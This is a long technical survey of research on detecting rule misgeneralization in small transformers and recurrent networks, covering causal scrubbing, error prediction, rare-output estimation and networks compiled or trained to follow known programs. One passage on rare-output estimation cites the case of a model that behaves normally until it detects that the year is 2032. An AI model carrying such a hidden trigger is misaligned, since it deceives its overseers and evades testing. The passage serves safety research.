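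Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always agree on the data, as Redwood Research itself states. This is its most serious limitation for detecting misgeneralization. On Li and colleagues' ordinary strings, the explanations "this part checks totals" and "this part checks nesting" would permit the same substitutions and so get the same score. A perfect score would therefore not show which rule the network follows on `())(`. One network may also have several valid explanations.

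*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later generalized a theory of when a readable algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. The "heuristic explanations" that inspired causal scrubbing have since also inspired attempts to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights.

### No errors located in the bracket checker

The researchers did not use their explanation to find strings that the checker gets wrong. They left the deliberately difficult strings out of all these tests because the network does poorly on them and its behaviour there would be harder to explain. A wrong rule would be most likely to show on those strings.

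The explanation could hardly have helped find the network's errors, because it describes an algorithm that is correct for every string and therefore predicts no errors. The errors must come from the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation does not capture.

A discrepancy between the network and the explanation isn't necessarily an error either. The head that computes p(i) also pays some attention to brackets before position i. If a share b of its attention goes to them, the quantity it computes is closer to

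p′(i) = b × (share of opening brackets before i) + (1 − b) × p(i).

At the last position of `)))(`, p is 1, so the original test fails. With b = 0.6, p′ is only 0.4, so the adjusted test passes. The count heads still reject the string because it has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In `())(`, those numbers are equal. With the same b, p′ is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the depth head detects the violation.

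This works in general. When the totals are equal, the brackets before position i and those from i onwards cannot both consist of more than half opening brackets. The head also gives more attention to each later bracket than to each earlier one, so p′ exceeds 1/2 exactly when p does. The adjustment raised one explanation's score from 77% to 84%, but the quirk it revealed was harmless. The researchers suspected that other irregularities in this head's attention cause some of the real errors. They suggested that approximating the attention pattern more closely could help predict difficult inputs, but did not try it.

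### Adding one to a binary number

Zhang and colleagues had the opposite kind of explanation, an algorithm that is wrong in a specific way. They studied transformers that learn recursive functions, which solve a problem by applying themselves to smaller pieces of it. Their simplest function adds one to a binary number:

- The successor of `1` is `10`.
- If the number ends in 0, change that 0 to 1.
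- If it ends in 1, change that 1 to 0 and apply the function to the digits before it.

For `1011`, the function changes the last two digits to 0 and then turns the remaining `10` into `11`, which gives `1100`. The transformers used two layers to read the number and two to write the answer one digit at a time. The largest training set contained the numbers from 1 to 131,072 with their successors. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks to read and write the digits in the usual order and others to do both in reverse.

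The researchers based their first guess on attention maps. With the digits in the usual order, one head in the last layer began to focus on a particular digit at the point where the answer switches to 0s. To test what triggers the switch, the researchers interfered with the network while it was writing. When they corrupted digits it had already written, it still completed the rest correctly. When they instead altered the signal for the position of the digit before the switch, it immediately began to write a 1 followed by 0s. A similar change near the end made it stop. The network was evidently following positions rather than working through the digits recursively.

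From this they reconstructed a shortcut:

1. Work out from the input where the part to be copied ends and where the answer should stop.
2. Copy that part.
3. Write a single 1.
4. Write 0s up to the stopping point.

The networks trained on reversed digits use a different shortcut. They write 0s until they have written a 1, then copy everything else. When Zhang and colleagues turned one of the early 0s into a 1, the network switched to copying and made no mistakes in about 93% of cases.

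### A predicted failure

The shortcut for the usual order works as long as the number contains a 0 that can become the single 1 of step 3:

| Input | Copied | Added | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1010` | `101` | `1` | `1011` | `1011` |
| `1011` | `1` | `100` | `1100` | `1100` |
| `1111` | nothing | `1000` | `1000` | `10000` |

In `1111` there is no such 0. The network looks for the position just before the run of 1s, which here falls in the padding in front of the number. The first digit of every number has its own symbol in this task, so the network has to output either that symbol or an ordinary 1 there. It outputs the first-digit symbol, continues with 0s, and stops one digit too early, giving 8 instead of 16.

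The networks failed on all-ones numbers every time. At the learning rate where the shortcut was clearest, 91% of all failures were answers with exactly one 0 too few. This is the basis for the paper's claim to have correctly predicted 91% of failure cases. As a detector of bad inputs, the shortcut has 100% precision on all-ones numbers and about 91% recall, although an answer could also be one digit short for another reason.

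These errors barely affect an ordinary test score. Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 consist entirely of 1s in binary, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be 99.99% accurate on that range. The mistakes also suggest that the network is consistently applying a rule that is almost correct, since a network that had lost track would not keep producing the right pattern with one digit missing.

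However, the explanation may not have predicted these failures. Zhang and colleagues describe the network's trouble with the deepest recursions before giving the explanation, so they may have known where the failures were before deriving them. Their follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), argues that one cannot identify these cases beforehand without understanding the learned algorithm. This is doubtful for `1111`, because binary numbers made up only of 1s are the only ones whose successor has an extra digit, and a careful programmer would test them without looking inside the network. The follow-up's other type of difficult input, such as `10111`, where the only 0 comes right after the first digit, is a less obvious choice for a test.

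Once the researchers knew the weak spots, they could partly repair them. When they repeated the two types of difficult input in the training data, the networks handled those inputs much better and did almost as well as before on other numbers. Giving the same examples more weight in each training update, without repeating them, made performance on other numbers worse.

### A shortcut that is correct, and a task without one

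The second task was to list the values in a tree, where each node can have a left and a right branch. If `a` is at the top with `c` on the left and `t` on the right, a preorder traversal gives `a c t` and an inorder traversal gives `c a t`. The networks were trained on 20,000 random trees and tested on trees with new shapes.

The networks could do preorder traversals of these new trees but failed completely at inorder ones. The written form of a tree already lists the values in preorder, so a network only has to copy them and skip the brackets. This is also a shortcut, but it gives the right answer for every tree, so a network that doesn't work recursively hasn't necessarily learned the wrong rule. The inorder networks were not competent at the task, so there was no near-miss rule to find in them.

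Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to carry out only one, two or three steps of a traversal. To find the important heads, they replaced one head's activations at a time with those from a different input and measured how much the answer changed. The networks seemed to use different tricks for trees of different depths. Replacing activations identified the most influential heads but not the complete procedure, and it did not produce a list of trees the networks would get wrong.

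### Preserving the loss or naming the errors

An explanation that preserves the loss accounts for what a network does on data that researchers already have, but misgeneralization appears on other data. A claim such as "this network will answer `1000` to `1111`" predicts a specific output for a specific input. Anyone who knows the intended rule can check whether the network gives that output and whether it is wrong. With enough such claims, researchers can calculate precision and recall, which they cannot do from a loss score of 88%.

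The Redwood Research author who doubted the loss scores came to a similar view. They proposed still using recovered loss to guide the search for explanations, but judging the explanations found by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the network or to distinguish different mechanisms inside it.

Checking the errors an explanation names doesn't show whether it has missed others, though. Zhang and colleagues' shortcut doesn't account for the remaining 9% of failures, and the explanation of the bracket checker named no errors even though the network made some. Scrubbing can at least show that much of a network's behaviour is still unexplained. Applying both tests to the same network would be useful, but neither group did so.

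Both explanations took a lot of skilled work, even though the networks were very small. Redwood's team had already analyzed the bracket checker in an earlier project, and still had to revise its explanation several times. Scrubbing can also take a lot of computation, since in the worst case the number of activations to compute grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues had to design their interventions around the details of one function, and made less progress on trees.

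The work may also have to be redone for each network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the head that marks the switch to 0s appeared at high learning rates but not at low ones. The networks trained at low rates also followed the shortcut less reliably on long numbers. Li and colleagues' attention detector is far less informative, but they could run it automatically on all 270 of their networks.

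Redwood Research suggested that algorithms could search for explanations, or that AI models could learn to write them, which would remove much of the labour. But if the search scored explanations only by the loss they recovered on ordinary data, it would not favour an explanation that describes the network's actual rule over one that describes the intended rule.

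## Networks that are almost always right

Zhang and colleagues' networks for adding one to a binary number failed on the 17 numbers up to 131,072 whose binary form is all 1s. A test on 1,000 random numbers from that range would miss all 17 about 88% of the time, and the experimenter would probably conclude that the network was perfect. When errors are this rare, a detector needs either a very large number of test inputs or a way to predict errors before observing them.

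### How many samples it takes to see an error

If a network gets a share p of inputs wrong, the chance that n random inputs include no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Measuring the error rate takes far more inputs than finding one error. The number of errors in a sample typically varies by about its own square root, so estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100 errors, or about 100/p inputs.

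| Error rate | Inputs for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Inputs to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 13,000 | 39,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

At a million strings a second, a small network could process the 3 billion inputs in the last row in 50 minutes. Running a large network on all of them would take too much compute.

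### Shortcuts that count

Transformers are prone to rare errors partly because of how they simulate automata. An automaton reads a string of T symbols in T steps, but a transformer has only one step per layer, and often fewer than ten layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that gives the same answers as the automaton but whose depth grows more slowly than T.

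One kind of shortcut treats each symbol as an instruction that changes the state, and combines neighbouring instructions in pairs. In PARITY, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay", so the string `1011` means switch, stay, switch, switch. The first pair combines into "switch" and the second into "stay", and these combine into "switch". Four symbols take two rounds of combining, and 1,000 take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, and that for many automata a fixed number of layers is enough at any length.

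One transformer layer can compute PARITY. Attention adds up the 1s, and the feed-forward part looks up whether the total is odd. This is correct if the lookup covers every possible total, but a trained network learns the lookup from examples, where some totals hardly ever occur. About one in 62,000 random 100-bit strings contains more than 70 ones.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings from the same source. They then changed the share of 1s in the PARITY strings. The transformer became less accurate as the share moved away from the 50% used in training, and it did worst on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. One would expect this from a network that counts the 1s and looks up the answer, though they did not trace the mechanism in its weights. An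 LSTM remained perfect, as did a transformer trained to write down the state after every symbol and to favour recent positions.

"Odd or even, for familiar totals" is a near-miss rule. Anyone who guesses that the network counts will know to test it on strings with unfamiliar totals. Without that guess, the only option is to test strings at random, and Liu and colleagues note that there are far too many strings of this length to confirm that a network is right on all of them.

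### Remembering one bit

According to the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, one can build any finite automaton by chaining simple reversible machines, like the two-state machine for PARITY, with flip-flops. A flip-flop stores one bit until a new bit overwrites it. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers can learn the flip-flop reliably.

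Each string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction `w` writes its bit to memory, `i` marks a bit to ignore, and the bit after `r` (read) must repeat the last bit written. For example, `w0 i1 i0 r0` is valid, but `w0 i1 w1 r0` is not, because the last bit written is 1. Every string has 256 instructions, starts with a write and ends with a read. The network has to predict only the bit after each read.

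In the training strings, 80% of the instructions are ignores, 10% are writes and 10% are reads. Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on sparse strings, which are almost all ignores, and on dense strings, which have few ignores. The fourth column of the table follows from these percentages:

| Test strings | Share of ignores | Reads tested | Reads 100 or more instructions after the last write | Transformers | LSTM |
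|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 26,508 | 1 in 54,000 | no errors | no errors |
| Sparse | 98% | 353,875 | 27% | some errors | no errors |
| Dense | 10% | 345,781 | practically none | some errors | no errors |

Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of the standard transformer, which had six layers and 19 million parameters. The copies answered most reads on sparse strings correctly, but their error rates varied too much between random seeds, and even during training, for a single figure to be representative. The LSTM, with 133,000 parameters and one twentieth of the training data, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

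The fourth column helps explain why an ordinary test finds no errors. Among the 160,000 strings that each transformer saw in training, only about 78 reads came 100 or more instructions after the last write. An ordinary test set of this size would contain, on average, half of one such read. Its 26,508 correct answers show only that the error rate on ordinary strings is probably below about 1 in 8,800, assuming the reads are independent.

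Sparse and dense strings can all occur in training, but they are extremely unlikely. A long enough test on ordinary strings would therefore eventually expose the errors, unlike in Li and colleagues' bracket data, which contained no distinguishing inputs at all. If a network gets 1% of the long-gap reads wrong and everything else right, a 95% chance of seeing an error would take about 16 million reads on ordinary strings, but only about 1,100 on sparse ones.

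Liu and colleagues also tested language models of the time, with up to 20 billion parameters, on an English version of the task. In each sequence, Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate fruit, and the model had to report the state of the light. All the models became less accurate as the sequences grew longer.

### Remedies for the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to see what would remove the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin. In 6 of 25 runs with this change, they found no errors on any of the three kinds of string. But this remedy requires knowing which rare strings the network will get wrong.

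More ordinary data, longer training and larger networks helped much less, and gains on sparse strings often came with more errors on dense ones. Errors on sparse strings fell by a factor of about 100 when half of the numbers that represent each symbol were randomly disabled during training. Penalizing thinly spread attention also helped on sparse strings, and fixed position encodings helped on dense ones. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors.

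Liu and colleagues insist on zero errors because a larger computation may use many flip-flops, so small error rates add up. If a computation depends on 1,000 reads and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong 63% of the time.

### What inspection explained

Two pieces of theory suggest how the errors could arise. The first is dilution. If the raw attention scores all lie between −σ and σ, the largest share of attention that one position can receive in a string of T symbols is

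e^(2σ) / (T − 1 + e^(2σ)).

With e^(2σ) = 1,000, this is 91% for 100 symbols, 66% for 512 and 9% for 10,000. Dilution doesn't always cause errors, because the ignored bits may contribute nothing to the result. But on dense strings, the last write competes with many more earlier writes than it did in training.

The second explanation applies even if attention goes entirely to the position with the highest score. Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that encodes each position as a steadily growing number. Its attention scores can include a term proportional to the product of the attending position and the attended position. If the coefficient is positive, a recent ignore outscores the last write in a long enough string. If it is negative, an old write outscores a newer one. The network can work at every length only if the coefficient is exactly zero.

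In small networks trained with the penalty on thinly spread attention, the attention maps were often easy to read, and some matched the ideal solution, which puts all attention on the most recent write. Others were just as sharp but focused on the wrong write, and the network gave the wrong answer. In one test on a string of 834 symbols, the attention first went to the correct write and then drifted to recent symbols that contained no useful information. Networks trained without the penalty sometimes put more attention on a wrong symbol than on the right one and still answered correctly.

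The theory and the maps show several ways a transformer can fail at this task, but they don't show which one caused a given error in the 19-million-parameter networks. They also did not produce a list of strings these networks would get wrong.

It's also unclear whether the networks follow a near-miss rule. A network that lost every write after a fixed number of instructions would follow one, but the observed errors occurred at many distances from the last write. These errors look more like scattered lapses of competence, unless they follow a rule that nobody has found.

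### Reading an error rate from ten weights

In a small enough network, one can calculate the error rate from the weights and identify exactly which inputs the network gets wrong. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Their tasks are simple algorithms rather than formal languages, but the right answer is always known. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

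ARC aims to produce a "mechanistic estimate" of a network's accuracy, deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from a sample of its answers. Causal scrubbing scores an explanation, whereas a mechanistic estimate is a prediction of the accuracy, so one can check it directly.

The smallest network in ARC's worked examples reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It is a recurrent network with two hidden units and ten parameters. ARC's calculation runs as follows:

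1. Let D be the network's score for the second position minus its score for the first. The network chooses the second position if D is positive, which is correct when x₁ is smaller than x₀.
2. The network only multiplies by constants, adds, and replaces negative numbers with zero. As a result, D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane.
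3. In four of the regions, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to prove that D always has the right sign.
4. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network's answer changes on exactly that line only if a₀ = a₁. In the trained network, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.
5. The network's answer therefore changes along a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048, which is about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct one. Over the two regions, the wrong answers fill an angle of 1/2,048.
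6. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so all directions in the plane are equally likely. The error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas measuring the rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million inputs. The calculation also shows what rule the network learned. If a₀ is slightly larger than a₁, the network in effect compares x₁ with 1.0005 × x₀, so given 1 and 1.0003, it wrongly picks the second number as the smaller. ARC could also make the network always correct by setting all ten weights to 1 or −1 with the right signs.

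ARC has a stricter test of whether it fully understands a network, which it calls surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact about the weights would have been without training and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given those facts. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the four comparisons in step 3 for 4 bits, and the two near-equalities in step 4 for 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

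### Where the calculation breaks down

| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | far cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The method for the smallest network checks every region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, and it built by hand an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

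The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this, so ARC looked for meaningful quantities in its 16 hidden units. One unit approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Several others compute the largest number with one particular position left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

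But this doesn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 units are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built one. The approximations also introduce errors that grow as the analysis reaches more complicated units. ARC can therefore plausibly explain part of the algorithm but can't use that explanation to calculate how often the network fails.

The 432-parameter network gets about one sequence in 21 wrong, so its errors are easy to find by sampling. ARC uses it to test whether researchers can predict an error rate at all by understanding the weights, since a method that fails on this network can hardly be trusted to predict errors too rare to sample. ARC has set an open challenge to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, but nobody appears to have met it yet.

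Progress since January has been on other kinds of network. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates for wide feed-forward networks with random weights. Using about as much computation as running the network on N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with less than 30% error. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), supports the advantage over sampling with theory and experiments. However, these networks are untrained, so they have not learned a rule that could be right or wrong. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited others to improve on the method in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest also uses random networks, initially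 with eight hidden layers of 256 units.

This work is motivated by ARC's matching sampling principle, which is roughly the conjecture that for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimate is at least as good as sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC had also conjectured that one can always do strictly better than sampling. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger claim is true in several cases but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not refute the weaker, original principle.

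### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Another line of work estimates how often a network produces a particular rare output, based on a less complete understanding of the network. The concern is a model that behaves well on almost every input and badly on a few. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

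Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a given word or symbol would be the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no examples and give an estimate of zero.

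Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only if 20 random bits are all 1, which happens about once in a million samples. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.9, all 20 are 1 in about 12% of samples. Weighting each of these samples by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.0000078, gives the correct average of about one in a million. Testing flip-flop networks on sparse strings also makes rare errors more common, but without the correction.

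Wu and Hilton's first importance-sampling method, ITGIS, chooses each symbol of the input independently, favouring symbols that tend to raise the model's score for the target output. Their second, MHIS, moves between inputs by changing one symbol at a time and visits inputs with high scores more often, so it can find combinations of symbols that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find an input that triggers the output. QLD splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. GLD is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

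The table gives the average loss, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every output | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | **1.37** | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | **1.65** | **1.48** |

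Importance sampling performed best at every model size. ITGIS was best for the smallest model and MHIS for the larger ones, probably because combinations of symbols matter more in larger models. But even the lowest average loss was about the same as the loss from an estimate ten times too high.

Like the search for counterexamples with L*, importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but it's easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. They remain interested in extrapolation for this reason, although QLD performed worse than importance sampling even with many more samples, because its two parts are not really independent.

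The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Many of Wu and Hilton's estimates were zero, for which their loss is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. They also introduce a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it could split a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method works on the model's activations, so it doesn't need to find actual inputs.

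When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to estimate too high. That bias helps someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure, but it would produce more false alarms in a search for near-miss rules.

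None of these studies estimated how often a network breaks a known rule, though formal languages would suit such a test well. The rare event would be an answer that differs from the intended rule, which a program can check for any string. The estimate would still depend on the input distribution. On strings from Li and colleagues' training source, even a perfect estimator would give an error rate of zero for a network that only counts brackets. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input that might occur in deployment. For brackets, uniformly random strings would meet this condition, and ordinary sampling would then find the errors almost immediately.

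## Networks built to follow a program known in advance

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the intended rule but had to infer the learned rule from the network's answers. Another approach is to write a program first and then make a network that follows it. If this works, researchers can compare a detector's output with the program.

### Compiling a bracket check into weights

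Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns them into feed-forward layers. Select-aggregate operations pick out certain positions and average a value over them, and Tracr turns these into attention heads.

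One of Lindner and colleagues' programs checks balanced brackets. The table follows the string `())(` through a version for one type of bracket, leaving out the step that locates the end of the string:

| Step of the program | Part of the transformer | Result for `())(` |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the opening brackets | feed-forward | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Mark the closing brackets | feed-forward | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
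| Average each set of marks over the symbols so far | attention | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Subtract the second average from the first to get the balance | feed-forward | 1, 0, −1/3, 0 |
| Mark the positions where the balance is below 0 | feed-forward | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Average those marks over the whole string | attention | 1/4 |
| Check that the balance at the last position is 0 | feed-forward and attention | yes |
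| Accept if that check passes and the average is 0 | feed-forward | reject |

Without the test for a negative balance, the program only counts. The compiler could therefore build a network that follows the Equal-Count rule as easily as one that follows the Nested rule.

Tracr compiles a program as follows:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the string length are limited.
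3. Translate each node into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions for every quantity in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps at each position.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because every quantity has its own place. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to recover the program from the compiled weights. This decompiler reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. Such a decompiler would be an ideal detector of misgeneralization because it outputs the learned rule as code, but Thurnherr and Riesen attribute their decompiler's success to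 the simple form of compiled weights.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the quantities into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers remained almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer followed its program exactly, so the program was no longer a reliable record of how the network produced its answers. The network seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the program used a separate direction for each possible position.

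### Training a network to have a given structure

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses ordinary training instead of a compiler. The method assigns each variable in a program to a part of the network. It then runs the program and the network on one input, but sets a variable and the matching part of the network to the values they would have on another input. Training pushes the network to match the program's output after this swap. If the training loss reaches zero, the program is a correct simplified description of the network's computation for every such swap.

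Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two hidden units are supposed to store one input each:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. But if h₁ comes from the input (true, false), where it is 0.45, and h₂ comes from (false, true), where it is 0.5, the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". The program would combine two "true" values and output "true". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, so the network's interchange accuracy is 81.25% although its ordinary accuracy is 100%. A single training update raised the interchange accuracy to 100%.

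This method never swaps the activations of parts of the network that have no assigned role, so those parts can still influence the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter version that also swaps these activations and penalizes any change in the output. They used it to train 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, which fills in the missing name at the end of a sentence about two people. For example, it should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed an apple to" with "Mary". In the 16 main networks, swapping the activations of a part with no assigned role usually changed none of the answers and never changed more than 9% of them.

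Evan Anders extended this work in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (2024), pointing out that two spare parts could compensate for each other if training swapped only one at a time. Anders therefore swapped a random half of the spare parts at once, and Gupta and colleagues adopted a similar change for 69 of their networks.

Anders also trained a bracket checker to follow a hand-drawn circuit. The circuit has an "elevation" test (the depth ends at zero) and a "horizon" test (the depth never falls below zero). Random unbalanced strings mostly fail both tests, so swapping one test's result rarely changes the answer. To make swaps change the answer more often, Anders made half of the training strings fail exactly one test. Training this structure into the network therefore relied on inputs that distinguish the two tests, which Li and colleagues had deliberately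 left out.

### How well circuit finders recover the structure

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that a network uses for a task. Automatic circuit finders score each connection by its importance, and researchers can check these scores on a network whose circuit is known. The measure used here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside it.

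Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit finders on their 16 main networks. One of them, ACDC, works backwards through the network and removes each connection that barely affects the output. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches off unnecessary parts. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than one from subnetwork probing 74% of the time. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand hadn't clearly shown which of the two was better. ACDC also beat attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, but it was statistically tied with a refined version that uses integrated gradients.

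Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, scored a wider range of methods on one network trained to have a known circuit:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, three variants | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, two variants | 0.71 and 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 |
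| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.71 |

Exact patching did worse than its approximations and worse than chance, which is odd. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that measuring each connection separately can miss joint effects. Even the random scores differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06, so small differences between methods on this one network mean little.

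Even a perfect AUROC would not be enough to identify the learned rule. Suppose someone changes "below 0" to "below −1/2" in the compiled bracket check. The network would then accept `())(`, whose balance falls only to −1/3, but still reject `)(`, whose balance falls to −1. This is a near-miss rule on Li and colleagues' training data. Its circuit has the same connections as the correct one and differs only in the contents of one feed-forward part. A circuit finder could help catch a network that lacks the test for negative balances, but not one that applies the test with the wrong threshold.

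### How closely these networks resemble ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues object that compiled networks are too artificial for tuning or comparing circuit finders. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every quantity has its own dimensions, whereas ordinary networks are thought to pack many quantities into overlapping directions. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of weights in a feed-forward layer diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for their own network, where zero would mean identical distributions.

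They also removed the parts that ACDC rejected, at various thresholds, and measured how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the results for their networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. This comparison is better evidence than a comparison of weights, because two networks can have similar weight distributions but compute very different things. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability method, not a full validation.

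The trained networks are more realistic, but their circuits are less certain. One computes the same bracket balance as in the table above. When Gupta and colleagues set a spare part of this network to zero, the output typically changed noticeably on 75% of inputs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. Anders judged that some of the earlier tasks were pure memorization and others did not work as intended, but counted the bracket task among the five most robust.

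The way these networks are trained may also distort the comparison between methods. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. The small gradients could explain why plain attribution patching did badly.

For misgeneralization, the biggest problem is that strict training controls the spare parts only on inputs like those in training, and Gupta and colleagues note that these parts may behave differently on other inputs. A network trained only on Li and colleagues' ordinary strings could pass every swap and still do something unplanned on `())(`. To be sure which rule the network follows, an experimenter would have to train it on inputs where the rules give different answers, or check its answers on such inputs afterwards. Compiled networks don't have this problem within the string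 length they were built for.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Using a planted program as an answer key also assumes that it is the only correct explanation of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

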